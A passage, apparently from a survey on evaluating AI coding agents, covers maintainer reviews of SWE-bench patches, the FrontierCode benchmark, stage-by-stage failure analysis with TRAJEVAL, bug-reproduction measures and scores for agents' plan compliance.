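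Some conditions of the study worked against the agents. They had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. The maintainers could not use their normal automated checks, which no longer ran on the old versions of the projects that the study had to use. METR did tell them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Other conditions helped the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The study used a single scaffold, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

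METR concludes that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified should not be read as the ability to resolve 60% of real issues. Its results support this well, at least for the models it tested. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also does not claim that it compared agents with people on equal terms, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

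### Turning a maintainer's standards into a benchmark

Four maintainers can't review the patches from every new model. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a benchmark in which maintainers write down their standards once, and each patch is then checked against them using tests and language models. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models, so it competes with the companies whose models it ranks.

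Version 2.0 appeared in October 2026 and largely keeps the method that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, described four months earlier. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description and the project's general guidelines, and has to work out the rest from the code. Several kinds of check then apply to its patch:

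| Aspect | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests. On complex tasks, a language model may first adapt them to the names and wording in the agent's code |
| Damage and tidiness | The project's build, style and regression checks must finish without errors |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem |
| Scope | Limits on which files the agent may touch and how much it may change |
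| Code quality | A language model rates the change against a criterion written in plain English |

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would reject a patch that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as a readability issue. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose a task has two blockers with weights of 5 and 3 and two non-blockers with a weight of 1 each. A patch that fails only one non-blocker scores 0.9. A patch that fails only the smaller blocker scores 0, although the weighted share alone would give it 0.7.

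One of the original tasks, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent had to write a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each of these warnings. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

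Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects than the first version and has 43% more blockers. It also gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers unstated conditions that an agent should infer from the request and the code. If the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, a thorough agent fixes both. Reviewers do expect this. But someone could use the same argument to defend some of the unfair tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, so the fairness of these conditions depends heavily on whether a maintainer's idea of an obvious inference is reasonable.

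### How far to trust FrontierCode

To test the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then writes a valid solution with a different design to see whether it fails unfairly. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores distinguish them. A Cognition researcher reviews every task. For version 2.0, the company audited the reference solutions more closely, and in 80% of tasks they now differ from the change the project merged.

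Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere in the post, they use the same figure for false passes and false failures together, compared with "other leading benchmarks", so it is unclear what the 81% covers. The figure also predates version 2.0. They report no blind review in which maintainers judged the same patches without the criteria, which would most directly test whether a high score means a mergeable patch. They also give no score for the projects' own merged changes, so there is no counterpart to METR's 68%.

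Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers an intermediate version, takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info". It also notes that models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the ranking partly reflects differences between scaffolds. There is no obvious sign that Cognition favours its own model, SWE-2, which came third of eight on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

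At the launch of version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Among the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions, the gap between first and last was 28 points on version 2.0 and 11 points on version 1.1. In Anthropic's launch comparison of 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The two were not on equal terms, because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium. However, more effort doesn't always help, as Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task.

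A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so Fable's score of 49.1% is not a merge rate. The share of its patches that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The choice of tasks affects the score even more. On the first version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. FrontierCode is therefore more useful for ranking agents than for predicting how many of their patches a given team would accept.

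### Running a small review

A team can get a rough version of that prediction from its own reviewers. It can run the agent on recent issues from its own projects and give the reviewers a random sample of the patches that pass the tests. With recent issues, unlike METR's, the automated checks still run and the team's standards have had less time to change.

The review queue also includes human patches for similar issues, as controls. Reviewers who remember a patch should not judge it. Before the review, someone else removes author names, commit messages and stray files from all the patches and formats the patches the same way. Reviewers see at most one patch per issue in each round. Style can still reveal that an agent wrote a patch, so it is worth asking reviewers to guess the source after each decision. If they are nearly always right, the blinding has failed and the evaluators should report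 that.

The form can start from METR's three reasons, but "code quality" is too broad for a developer to know what to fix. Separate entries for hard-to-read code, broken conventions, changes in the wrong place and unnecessary changes would be more useful. Reviewers should tick every reason that applies and mark the main one, so that style problems are recorded even when the patch also has a functional error. They should also estimate how many minutes of work the patch needs before they would merge it, because one rejected patch may only need a variable renamed while another needs a rewrite.

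Suppose reviewers accept 40 of 100 passing agent patches and 34 of 50 human ones. Dividing the agent rate by the human rate gives an adjusted rate of 0.40 / 0.68 = 59%, with a sampling error of about 18 points either way. If the agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks, about 24% of all tasks end with a patch that these reviewers would accept, or 35% after the adjustment. Both figures belong in the report, since the lower one is closer to what the team would experience. The unadjusted rates are enough to compare two agents with the same reviewers and similar issues, because dividing both by 0.68 can't change their order.

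Evaluators can then give the agent the reviewers' comments and let it try once more, which METR's agents could not do. A large rise in acceptance on the second attempt would suggest that the agent mainly lacked information about the project's standards. Evaluators can also turn recurring comments into automatic checks like those FrontierCode uses, such as a limit on the files a patch may touch or a rule that new tests must fail on the old code.

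## Finding the stage at which a repair failed

Tests and maintainer reviews are both applied to the finished patch. To find out where a failed run went wrong, evaluators divide it into stages, each with its own aim. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues separate finding the code, repairing it, validating the patch and choosing among candidate patches. They treat these as functions rather than fixed steps, since an agent can move back and forth between them. The table below uses a slightly finer division, which suits a single repair. In it, a relevant file or function is one that the reference patch changes.

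| Stage | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Finding the files | Share of the relevant files that the agent opened |
| Reading the functions | Share of the relevant functions that the agent saw |
| Reproducing the bug | Reproduction success rate and coverage of the changed code |
| Editing | Share of the relevant functions that the agent edited |
| Checking | Share of passing checks that could have detected the bug, and whether the agent ran the relevant existing tests |

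### Comparing a run with the reference patch

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, introduced a method called TRAJEVAL that measures three of these stages: search, read and edit. It first lists the files and functions that the reference patch changes, on average 1.4 files and 2.1 functions per task. It then goes through the trajectory and collects the files the agent opened, the functions that appeared in the output it received, and the functions it edited. For each stage, it computes two numbers:

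recall = relevant items the agent reached / all relevant items

precision = relevant items the agent reached / all items the agent reached

The search stage is scored on files, and the read and edit stages are scored on functions. Recall shows whether the agent reached the code that needed changing, and precision shows how much other code it went through. A function counts as read once its code is displayed to the agent, even if the model doesn't use it.

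Each failed run then gets one of four labels, based only on recall:

1. If search recall is below 0.5, the agent did not find the files.
2. Otherwise, if read recall is below 0.5, it found the files but missed the functions.
3. Otherwise, if edit recall is below 0.5, it read the right functions but edited the wrong place.
4. Otherwise, it edited the right place but wrote a wrong patch.

The label names the earliest stage that fell short, because a file that the agent leaves out at the start is unavailable to every later stage (Jarmak, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

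Suppose the reference patch changes two functions in one file. An agent opens four files, including the relevant one. It reads six functions, including both relevant ones, then edits only one of those two, along with a function that didn't need changing.

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Read | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Edit | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

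No recall is below 0.5, so the run gets the fourth label, right place but wrong patch. That label is generous, because the agent never edited the second function. With a threshold of 0.7, the same run would count as having edited the wrong place. Many fixes change only one or two functions, so a small change in the threshold can change the labels of many runs.

### What 16,758 runs showed

Kim and colleagues applied the method to 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three scaffolds: SWE-agent, OpenHands and LiveSWEAgent, which offers only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Kim and colleagues describe five of the models as capable: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-235B. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, resolved less than 15% of SWE-bench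 Verified in SWE-agent.

On SWE-bench Verified, 60 to 69% of the capable models' failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands were wrong patches in the right place. When Kim and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, this remained the most common type of failure for all five models in SWE-agent, although GPT-5's share fell from 68.1% to 55.8% at 0.7. It was the most common type for only three of the five in LiveSWEAgent, where Qwen3-Coder-480B most often missed the right functions. This suggests that the tools an agent has for viewing code affect where it fails.

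The picture was different on PolyBench Verified. These are the shares of failed runs in SWE-agent:

| Model and benchmark | Files not found | Functions missed | Wrong place edited | Right place, wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5, PolyBench Verified | 18.8% | 41.3% | 8.7% | 31.2% |
| All seven models, SWE-bench Verified | 19.3% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 56.9% |
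| All seven models, PolyBench Verified | 47.0% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

Across all seven models, not finding the files was the most common failure on PolyBench Verified, both here and in OpenHands (37.9%). The two weak models account for much of this. Qwen3-8B failed to find the files in 99.2% of its failed SWE-agent runs. In 12 of the 15 combinations of capable model and scaffold, the most common failure was finding the files but missing the functions. A strong model would therefore probably gain more from better navigation within files than from better file search, which is what a developer would work on if they went by the average.

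"Right place, wrong patch" also includes failures that don't fit its name. The formula for edit recall refers to the functions changed in the final patch, but the published procedure collects every edit made during the run. The results must come from the published procedure, because some of these runs ended with a patch that did not change the relevant file. Kim and colleagues sorted the 914 failures of this type from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified into smaller groups. They labelled 161 as edits to the wrong function in the right file and 16 as runs that made no edit to that file. Neither group fits the definition. Counting both as wrong-place failures would lower GPT-5's share from 68% to about 53%, which is still the largest.

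In about a fifth of its failed runs, GPT-5 read the right function and then edited something else. To see whether confirming the right file would help, Kim and colleagues reran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks and sent it a message whenever it opened a file that the reference patch changes. Its resolve rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%. A real user has no reference patch, so they also tried sending the message when GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of the six other models had opened in parallel runs on the same task.

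With this substitute, GPT-5 resolved 69.0%, a gain of 3.0 points. It solved 39 tasks that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. If the messages had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the result is inconclusive. One likely weakness is that many of the messages confirmed a wrong file, since only 52.4% of the files the models agreed on were in the reference patch. The method also requires runs from six other models, which is a lot of computation for three points even if the gain is real.

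### Correct fixes that the agent destroyed

In the largest group of failures, 39.7% of the 914, the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. Kim and colleagues call this coherence collapse. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the relevant file at least three times without settling on a fix. In the other 97, it wrote something close to the reference patch and later overwrote or broke it.

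One of these 97 runs was Qwen3-32B's attempt at a Django task. Django was adding a maximum-length check to text fields that had no maximum, and the fix was to add the check only when a maximum exists. At step 34, the agent made exactly the maintainers' change. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error.

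Long runs don't fully explain why agents lose nearly correct fixes. When runs were divided into quarters by length, about 10 to 11% of the runs in each quarter lost such a fix. The share of runs with repeated editing but no result rose from 10.5% in the shortest quarter to 52.9% in the longest, but the longest runs may be long because the agent kept making failed edits.

In five of the 97 runs, the lost edit was identical to the reference patch apart from spacing. Kim and colleagues restored these five edits, and all five passed the benchmark's tests, as expected, because SWE-bench includes only tasks whose reference patch passes. This confirms that the agents had solved these tasks and then undone their work, but it doesn't show that an agent could tell which of its edits to keep.

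Kim and colleagues propose that the scaffold save any edit that passes the tests, and they estimate that testing after every edit could mean 10 to 40 times as many test runs. The agent would also need its own test that reproduces the bug, because the fail-to-pass tests are hidden from it and the project's existing tests usually pass on the faulty code too. The possible gain is also small. Another 25 of the lost edits were nearly identical to the reference patch, so at most about 30 of the 1,607 failed runs in this part of the study, or 2%, look recoverable in this way.

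### Measuring reproduction

Reproducing a bug means writing a test that fails because of it. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turned SWE-bench's repair tasks into a benchmark for this skill. The agent receives the issue and the code, and writes tests instead of a fix. The evaluator runs the tests on the original code, then applies the reference patch and runs them again.

The reproduction success rate is the share of tasks on which at least one of the agent's tests fails before the real fix and passes after it, and none fails after it. The last condition excludes broken tests, which would fail on any code, and tests that require something the real fix doesn't do.

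The second measure, coverage of the changed code, gives partial information when reproduction fails:

coverage = (removed lines run + added lines run) / (all executable removed and added lines)

A modified line counts as one removed line and one added line. The evaluator checks removed lines in the original code and added lines in the patched code. A line counts as run only if the agent's tests execute it; runs by the project's existing tests don't count. If a fix removes two lines and adds four, and the agent's tests run both removed lines and three of the added ones, coverage is 5/6, or 0.83.

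A test can run every changed line without checking the result, so high coverage doesn't mean the agent reproduced the bug. An agent with high coverage and a low success rate finds the right code but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. If both are low, its tests run the wrong code.

*Echo* (2026) reports a system that reproduced 66.3% of the issues in the Verified version of this benchmark, and *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) applies the same two measures to several programming languages. These figures come from systems told to write tests, but an agent repairing a bug may not try to reproduce it.

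### Whether reproducing the bug helps

Ceka, Buratti and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*, studied what agents do when reproducing the bug is only part of the task. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, wrote a reproduction script on 98 to 99% of the tasks for which it produced a patch. SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, did so on 82 to 93%. The scripts triggered the bug much less often, at a rate of 41 to 57%. Even that may be too high, because for Agentless the researchers relied on messages the scripts themselves printed, such as "Issue reproduced".

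SWE-agent produced a patch that passed its own script but still failed the task on 18 to 30% of tasks, compared with 4 to 5% for Agentless. Ceka and colleagues think the fixed reproduction step may explain the difference.

The study observed existing runs, so it doesn't show that reproducing the bug causes agents to resolve more issues. A clearly written issue makes both reproduction and repair easier. Part of the association may also arise because finding the code helps agents reproduce the bug. When Ceka and colleagues added the likely files and functions to the prompt for Agentless, the number of scripts that reproduced the issue rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. Mündler and colleagues found that skill at repair and reproduction generally go together, but that success at one on a particular issue does not predict success at the other.

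An experiment that changes the agent's behaviour is better evidence. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed the instructions given to four models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks with its original instructions, and on nearly all of them when told to write at least one. It solved 359 of the 500 tasks with either set of instructions, although it solved 27 tasks only with the original instructions and another 27 only with the new ones. When Kimi K2 Thinking was told not to write test files, it solved 304 tasks instead of 317 and used about half as many input tokens. The number of tasks solved did not change significantly for any of the four models.

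The experiment covered test files in general and did not measure whether they reproduced the bug. It also did not count scripts whose names lacked the word "test". In the runs with the original instructions, the test files for a task contained, on average, more statements that print values than statements that check them. The result is therefore a reason to doubt the value of asking for more tests, but it is weaker evidence about good reproduction tests.

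There is some evidence that good reproduction tests help. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write tests and kept only the fixes that made a previously failing test pass. The share of correct fixes among those kept was more than twice as high as without the filter. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Doctor*, built an agent that writes several reproduction tests, observes the program as they run and uses the resulting diagnosis to write the patch. Averaged over five models, it resolved 59.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, 8.0 to 8.9 points more than the agents they compared it with. The diagnosis also contributed to that gain, so the gain can't be credited to reproduction alone.

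### Measuring the final checks

An agent that sees its test pass may still have learned nothing about the bug. It can check whether the test detects the bug by running it on the old code, which the agent in the Requests run never did.

In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) made this comparison for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol on 110 tasks. They saved each check the agent ran after its first edit, separated the test code from the fix, and reran the check on the original code and on the reference patch. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original code, so those checks could not have detected the bug. In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch after passing only such checks.

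A check that passes on the old code can still show that the fix has not broken something else. The project's existing tests matter more for that purpose, provided the agent picks relevant ones. Ceka and colleagues compared the test files that agents ran with those containing the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests. MASAI ran a relevant file in only 4% of cases and Agentless in 45%. AutoCodeRover reached 100%, but only because it runs all the tests by default. Agents resolved more of the tasks on which they had run relevant tests, though this is again a correlation.

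Better checks don't always lead to better patches. Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether the check passed on the original code. With this message, 13.6% of runs had no useful check, compared with 21.4% with a general reminder to consider what the check covers. The resolve rate was 66.8% with the message and 66.0% with the reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

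### When a valid fix lies elsewhere

TRAJEVAL assumes that the places the maintainers changed are the places that needed changing. An agent that repairs the bug somewhere else gets low edit recall even if its approach is sound. This does little harm when the patch passes, because only failed runs receive a label. But if the agent chooses a different, reasonable place and the patch fails because of one wrong detail or unfair tests, the developer would conclude from the label that the agent edited the wrong place or never found the files.

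Kim and colleagues reply that valid fixes rarely differ in location. They examined 350 tasks that at least two models had solved. In 93.7% of the tasks, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions, and in all 350 they changed at least one function in common.

This supports the method less than it seems. Tasks that several models solve are the easier ones, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. The tests also affect which fixes are in the sample, because the maintainers wrote the tests to go with the reference patch. In the pylint task described earlier, for example, a fix that used a different function name could never pass. Finally, the 93.7% measures how often models agree with each other, not with the maintainers.

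The same paper gives a more direct answer to the last question. Edit recall was below 0.8 in 106 of the successful runs (8.6%). Kim and colleagues inspected ten of those with a recall of zero. Some made only part of the maintainers' change, and others fixed the bug in a completely different way, for example in Django's code for content types instead of its general code for database fields. If failed runs behave similarly, the labels should describe a few hundred failures fairly well as a group but can't be trusted for any single one. They are probably less reliable for larger tasks, such as those in SWE-bench Pro, where there are more ways to structure a change.

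The reproduction and checking measures depend on the reference patch too. Of the checks in Xu and Wu's study that failed on the original code and passed on the agent's fix, 26.9% failed on the maintainers' fix. Some of those checks were probably tied to details of the agent's code, but others may have been fair checks of a different valid design.

Enlarging the set of relevant code does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tried adding every function that calls a changed function or is called by one, along with the files containing those functions. The list of relevant files became 11.7 times longer, average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and 4,379 runs were reclassified as not having found the relevant files. In most of those runs, the agent had opened the file that needed changing and had skipped files it may not have needed.

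Using several accepted fixes as references is more promising. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring recall against the combined locations of all the fixes, but this would penalise an agent for following only one of them. If one valid fix changes function A and another changes function B, an agent that edits only A would get a recall of 0.5. It is better to compute recall against each fix separately and keep the highest value. Evaluators can collect alternative fixes from other agents' passing patches, once a reviewer has confirmed they are correct. Where only the reference patch exists, a person should read a sample of the runs labelled as missing the files or editing the wrong place before anyone redesigns the agent's search.

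## Measuring whether an agent plans and keeps to its plan

Stage recall measures how much of the relevant code an agent reached, but not whether the agent worked in a sensible order. To evaluate planning, it helps to check separately whether the agent has a plan, whether the plan is good, and whether the agent follows it. A pass rate measures none of these, because an agent can pass by recalling a fix from its training data without planning, and it can follow a good plan and still write a wrong patch.

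Scaffolds such as SWE-agent and OpenHands give the model a general plan in their instructions: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. Nothing in the scaffold enforces the plan, so the model can skip steps. An agent can also write its own plan for a particular task, but most of the evidence so far concerns the general plans.

### Turning a run into a sequence of phases

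*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Graphectory, a method that turns an agent's trajectory into a graph. Each distinct action is a point, and arrows show the order in which the agent acted. The method also assigns each action to a phase of the repair: localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V).

The same command can serve different purposes, so its label may depend on the file involved and on whether the agent has already changed the program's code:

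| Action | Label before the first change | Label after it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that is not a test | P | P |
| Create or edit a test file | L | V |
| Search or read a file that is not a test | L | L |
| Search or read a test file | L | V |
| Run a Python script or the tests | L | V |

The sequence omits actions that fit no phase, such as submitting the patch. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which describes a tool for browsing these graphs, shows a run in which one command has two labels because the agent used it in both localization and validation.

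The letters, written in order, summarize the run. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared two SWE-agent runs that fixed the same Django issue with almost the same patch. The run with the model Devstral-small was L₅P₅LPV: five localization actions, five edits, another look at the code, a final edit and a test. The run with DeepSeek-V3 was L₆P: six localization actions and one edit, after which the agent submitted its patch without running any check.

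Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, label four phases with letters to compare runs with SWE-agent's own plan. N (navigate) covers searching and reading, and R (reproduce) covers writing and running new tests before the fix. P (patch) is an edit to the program, and V (validate) covers rerunning those tests or writing more after the fix. Running the project's existing tests is a separate phase that the standard plan doesn't include.

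A check of the phase labels gave a kappa of 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels therefore reliably record what kind of action the agent took, but they don't show whether the action achieved anything. For example, a test script can be labeled R even if it never triggers the bug.

### Scoring compliance

For a plan with m different phases, *From Plan to Action* defines three measures and combines them:

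phases covered = plan phases that appear in the run / m

phases in order = most plan phases whose first appearances are in the planned order / m

no outside phases = m / (m + number of different outside phases in the run)

compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × no outside phases)^(1/3)

The last line is the geometric mean, so a low value on one measure lowers the score even if the other two are perfect.

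In one of the paper's example runs, the agent only navigates and patches. These are two of the four planned phases, so coverage is 0.5. They are in the right order, but order also scores 0.5 because the formula divides by four. The agent adds no phases outside the plan, so the third score is 1, and compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

In another example, the agent writes reproduction tests (R) in steps 1 to 4, first navigates at step 5, patches (P) at step 8 and validates (V) at step 10. It covers all four phases, but only three of them, R, P and V, first appear in the planned order. The order score is therefore 0.75, and compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91.

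| Run, scored against N R P V | Covered | In order | No outside phases | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N P | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| N P V | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| R N P V | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| N R P V, plus the project's existing tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The second row fits the Requests run, whose test script counts as validation because the agent wrote it after the fix.

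The formula has some odd effects. Skipping a phase lowers two of the three measures, and doing it at the wrong time lowers one. Running the project's existing tests lowers the score, although it is good practice. A single action is enough to cover a phase. Only the first appearance of each phase counts, so an agent can return to navigation twenty times without lowering its score.

Scores for different plans are also not on the same scale. The sequence N P V scores 0.83 against the standard plan but 1.00 against a plan without reproduction. It is therefore better to report the three measures separately, along with the plan they refer to.

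### Eight versions of the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested what happens when the plan changes. They ran SWE-agent with four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, and analysed 16,991 trajectories. With the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-small resolved 64.8% of tasks, GPT-5 mini 56.3%, DeepSeek-R1 39.4% and DeepSeek-V3 38.4%. The other seven settings had these effects:

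| Change to the plan | Resolve rate compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for all four models: slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, much more for the DeepSeek models, especially R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Lower for all four, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Validation left out | Much lower for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Limited benefit, and some losses where the model did not already run such tests |
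| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost the same, except for a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Moderately lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; 196 tasks instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

The runs without a plan partly show whether these agents have their own. Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, in that order. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. Each model evidently has a habitual way of working, probably from training, but the recorded steps don't show whether it planned them in advance or chose each one as it went.

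Some of the changes in the table are weak evidence about planning. DeepSeek-V3 gained only five tasks from the new order. When Liu, Dehghan and colleagues kept only the 323 tasks on which this model had the same result in three runs with the standard plan, its resolve rate fell from 38.3% to 38%, or about one task.

DeepSeek-R1's large drops occurred because the model wrote commands in the wrong format, so the scaffold could not execute them. This happened in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction and in 413 runs when the plan asked for a closing summary. Asking for a summary at the end is unlikely to make the repair strategy worse, so the new wording seems to have disrupted the model's use of its tools.

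This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. The results for GPT-5 mini support the finding better, since it lost little without any plan but a lot when only validation was missing from the plan. This is probably because the model treats a step's absence from the plan as a sign to skip it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small both reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction.

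On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and plans. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, and often never reached validation. Models may have learned the typical steps for SWE-bench Verified tasks during training, which would lower their compliance on less familiar tasks. But the SWE-bench Pro tasks are also harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

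The SWE-bench Pro comparison is also small. It began with 266 Python tasks and kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan. This selection favours the standard plan, so the comparison is a poor test of which plan is best.

### Whether following the plan causes success

The same models attempted the same tasks with different plans, so the plan's wording caused any differences in resolve rate that are too large to be chance. But the experiment doesn't show that models do better because they obey the plan. The DeepSeek models often skipped or reordered steps of the standard plan, yet their resolve rates fell the most when it was removed.

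The direct comparison between compliance and success is only a correlation, and a weak one. These are the average compliance scores with the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Resolved runs | Unresolved runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.285 |

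Only the first two differences are statistically significant, and even those are small.

Task difficulty affects both plan compliance and success. GPT-5 mini often skips reproduction on easy tasks, which it usually solves anyway, and follows the plan more closely on harder ones. This helps explain why its failed runs have higher average compliance. On the hardest tasks, however, compliance is higher in resolved runs (0.83) than in unresolved ones (0.68).

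Failure can also cause low compliance. A run that crashes or runs out of budget before validation loses points for a phase it never reached. When the plan left out validation, DeepSeek-R1's unresolved runs averaged only 0.46 for compliance, and most of its runs had ended early because of badly formatted commands.

The reminders are better evidence that following the plan helps, because they reduced violations and raised every model's resolve rate without changing the plan. However, a message every five steps may help just by bringing the model back to the task after it has drifted into unrelated directories. Repeating the issue text at the same intervals would be a useful control, but none of the eight settings included it.

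Enforcing the plan seems to help too. Liu, Chen and colleagues built a monitor that follows the phase sequence during the run. If the agent tries to submit a patch without validating it, the monitor blocks the submission and shows the agent what is missing. They tried it on 86 cases where every SWE-agent run had been problematic, and the resolve rate improved by 11.9% on average. The monitor also warned agents about loops and failed actions, so the improvement can't all be credited to enforcing the plan.

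### When an agent is right to depart from the plan

A capable agent sometimes has good reason to ignore a general plan. If the issue names the faulty line and explains the error, writing a reproduction test first may waste steps. An agent that used its judgement and skipped the test would get a lower compliance score.

The experiment gives this objection some support. Adding steps early in the plan could lower an agent's resolve rate if they didn't match how the model already worked, even if they were sensible advice for a human developer, such as running the existing tests before starting work.

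The tasks that models solved only without a plan suggest one way a plan can do harm. Each model had between 11 and 34 such tasks, but only 4 to 16 after Liu, Dehghan and colleagues removed those with unstable results. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept revising its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

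These cases have other possible explanations. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suspect that some of the correct patches came from memory. Chance may also explain a few, even among the stable results. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail three times in a row about half the time, and may then succeed on the next attempt regardless of the plan.

These cases suggest that compliance is safer as a signal than as a target, although Liu, Dehghan and colleagues call for training models to follow the plans they are given. A low score is a reason to look at the run. For a step that an agent keeps skipping, the experiment suggests comparing runs in which the agent is reminded of the step with runs that use the ordinary instructions. If the reminders raise the resolve rate, the agent was probably wrong to skip the step. If they only make the runs longer, the plan probably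 needs changing.

Some instructions, such as a team's documentation rules, matter even if they don't affect whether the code works. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured how well agents follow the standing instructions that developers keep in a project's files. Scripts could check 2,053 of these instructions against real commits, and average compliance was 59.8%. Most instructions were either always followed or never followed, so a list of the ignored ones is more useful to a team than the average.

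### Judging the plan itself

Phase letters don't measure whether a plan suits the task. "Edit the parser, then test it" and "edit the database layer, then test it" produce the same sequence, although only one may fix the bug.

SWE-RPG, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, scores planning separately from writing the code. Each task has a reference plan, which averages about two steps, 2.5 file locations and 12 rules that the change must respect (Vaughan, 2026, *SWE-RPG*). The steps must be complete enough that code written from them alone does the same thing as the real fix. For each failed run, a judge model decides whether the agent first went wrong in clarifying the requirements, planning or coding. Its decisions matched the human consensus in 92% of 50 runs.

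Vaughan notes in another post on the benchmark that agents with similar resolve rates failed at different stages. However, a reference plan has the same weakness as a reference patch, because an agent may have a different plan that would also work.

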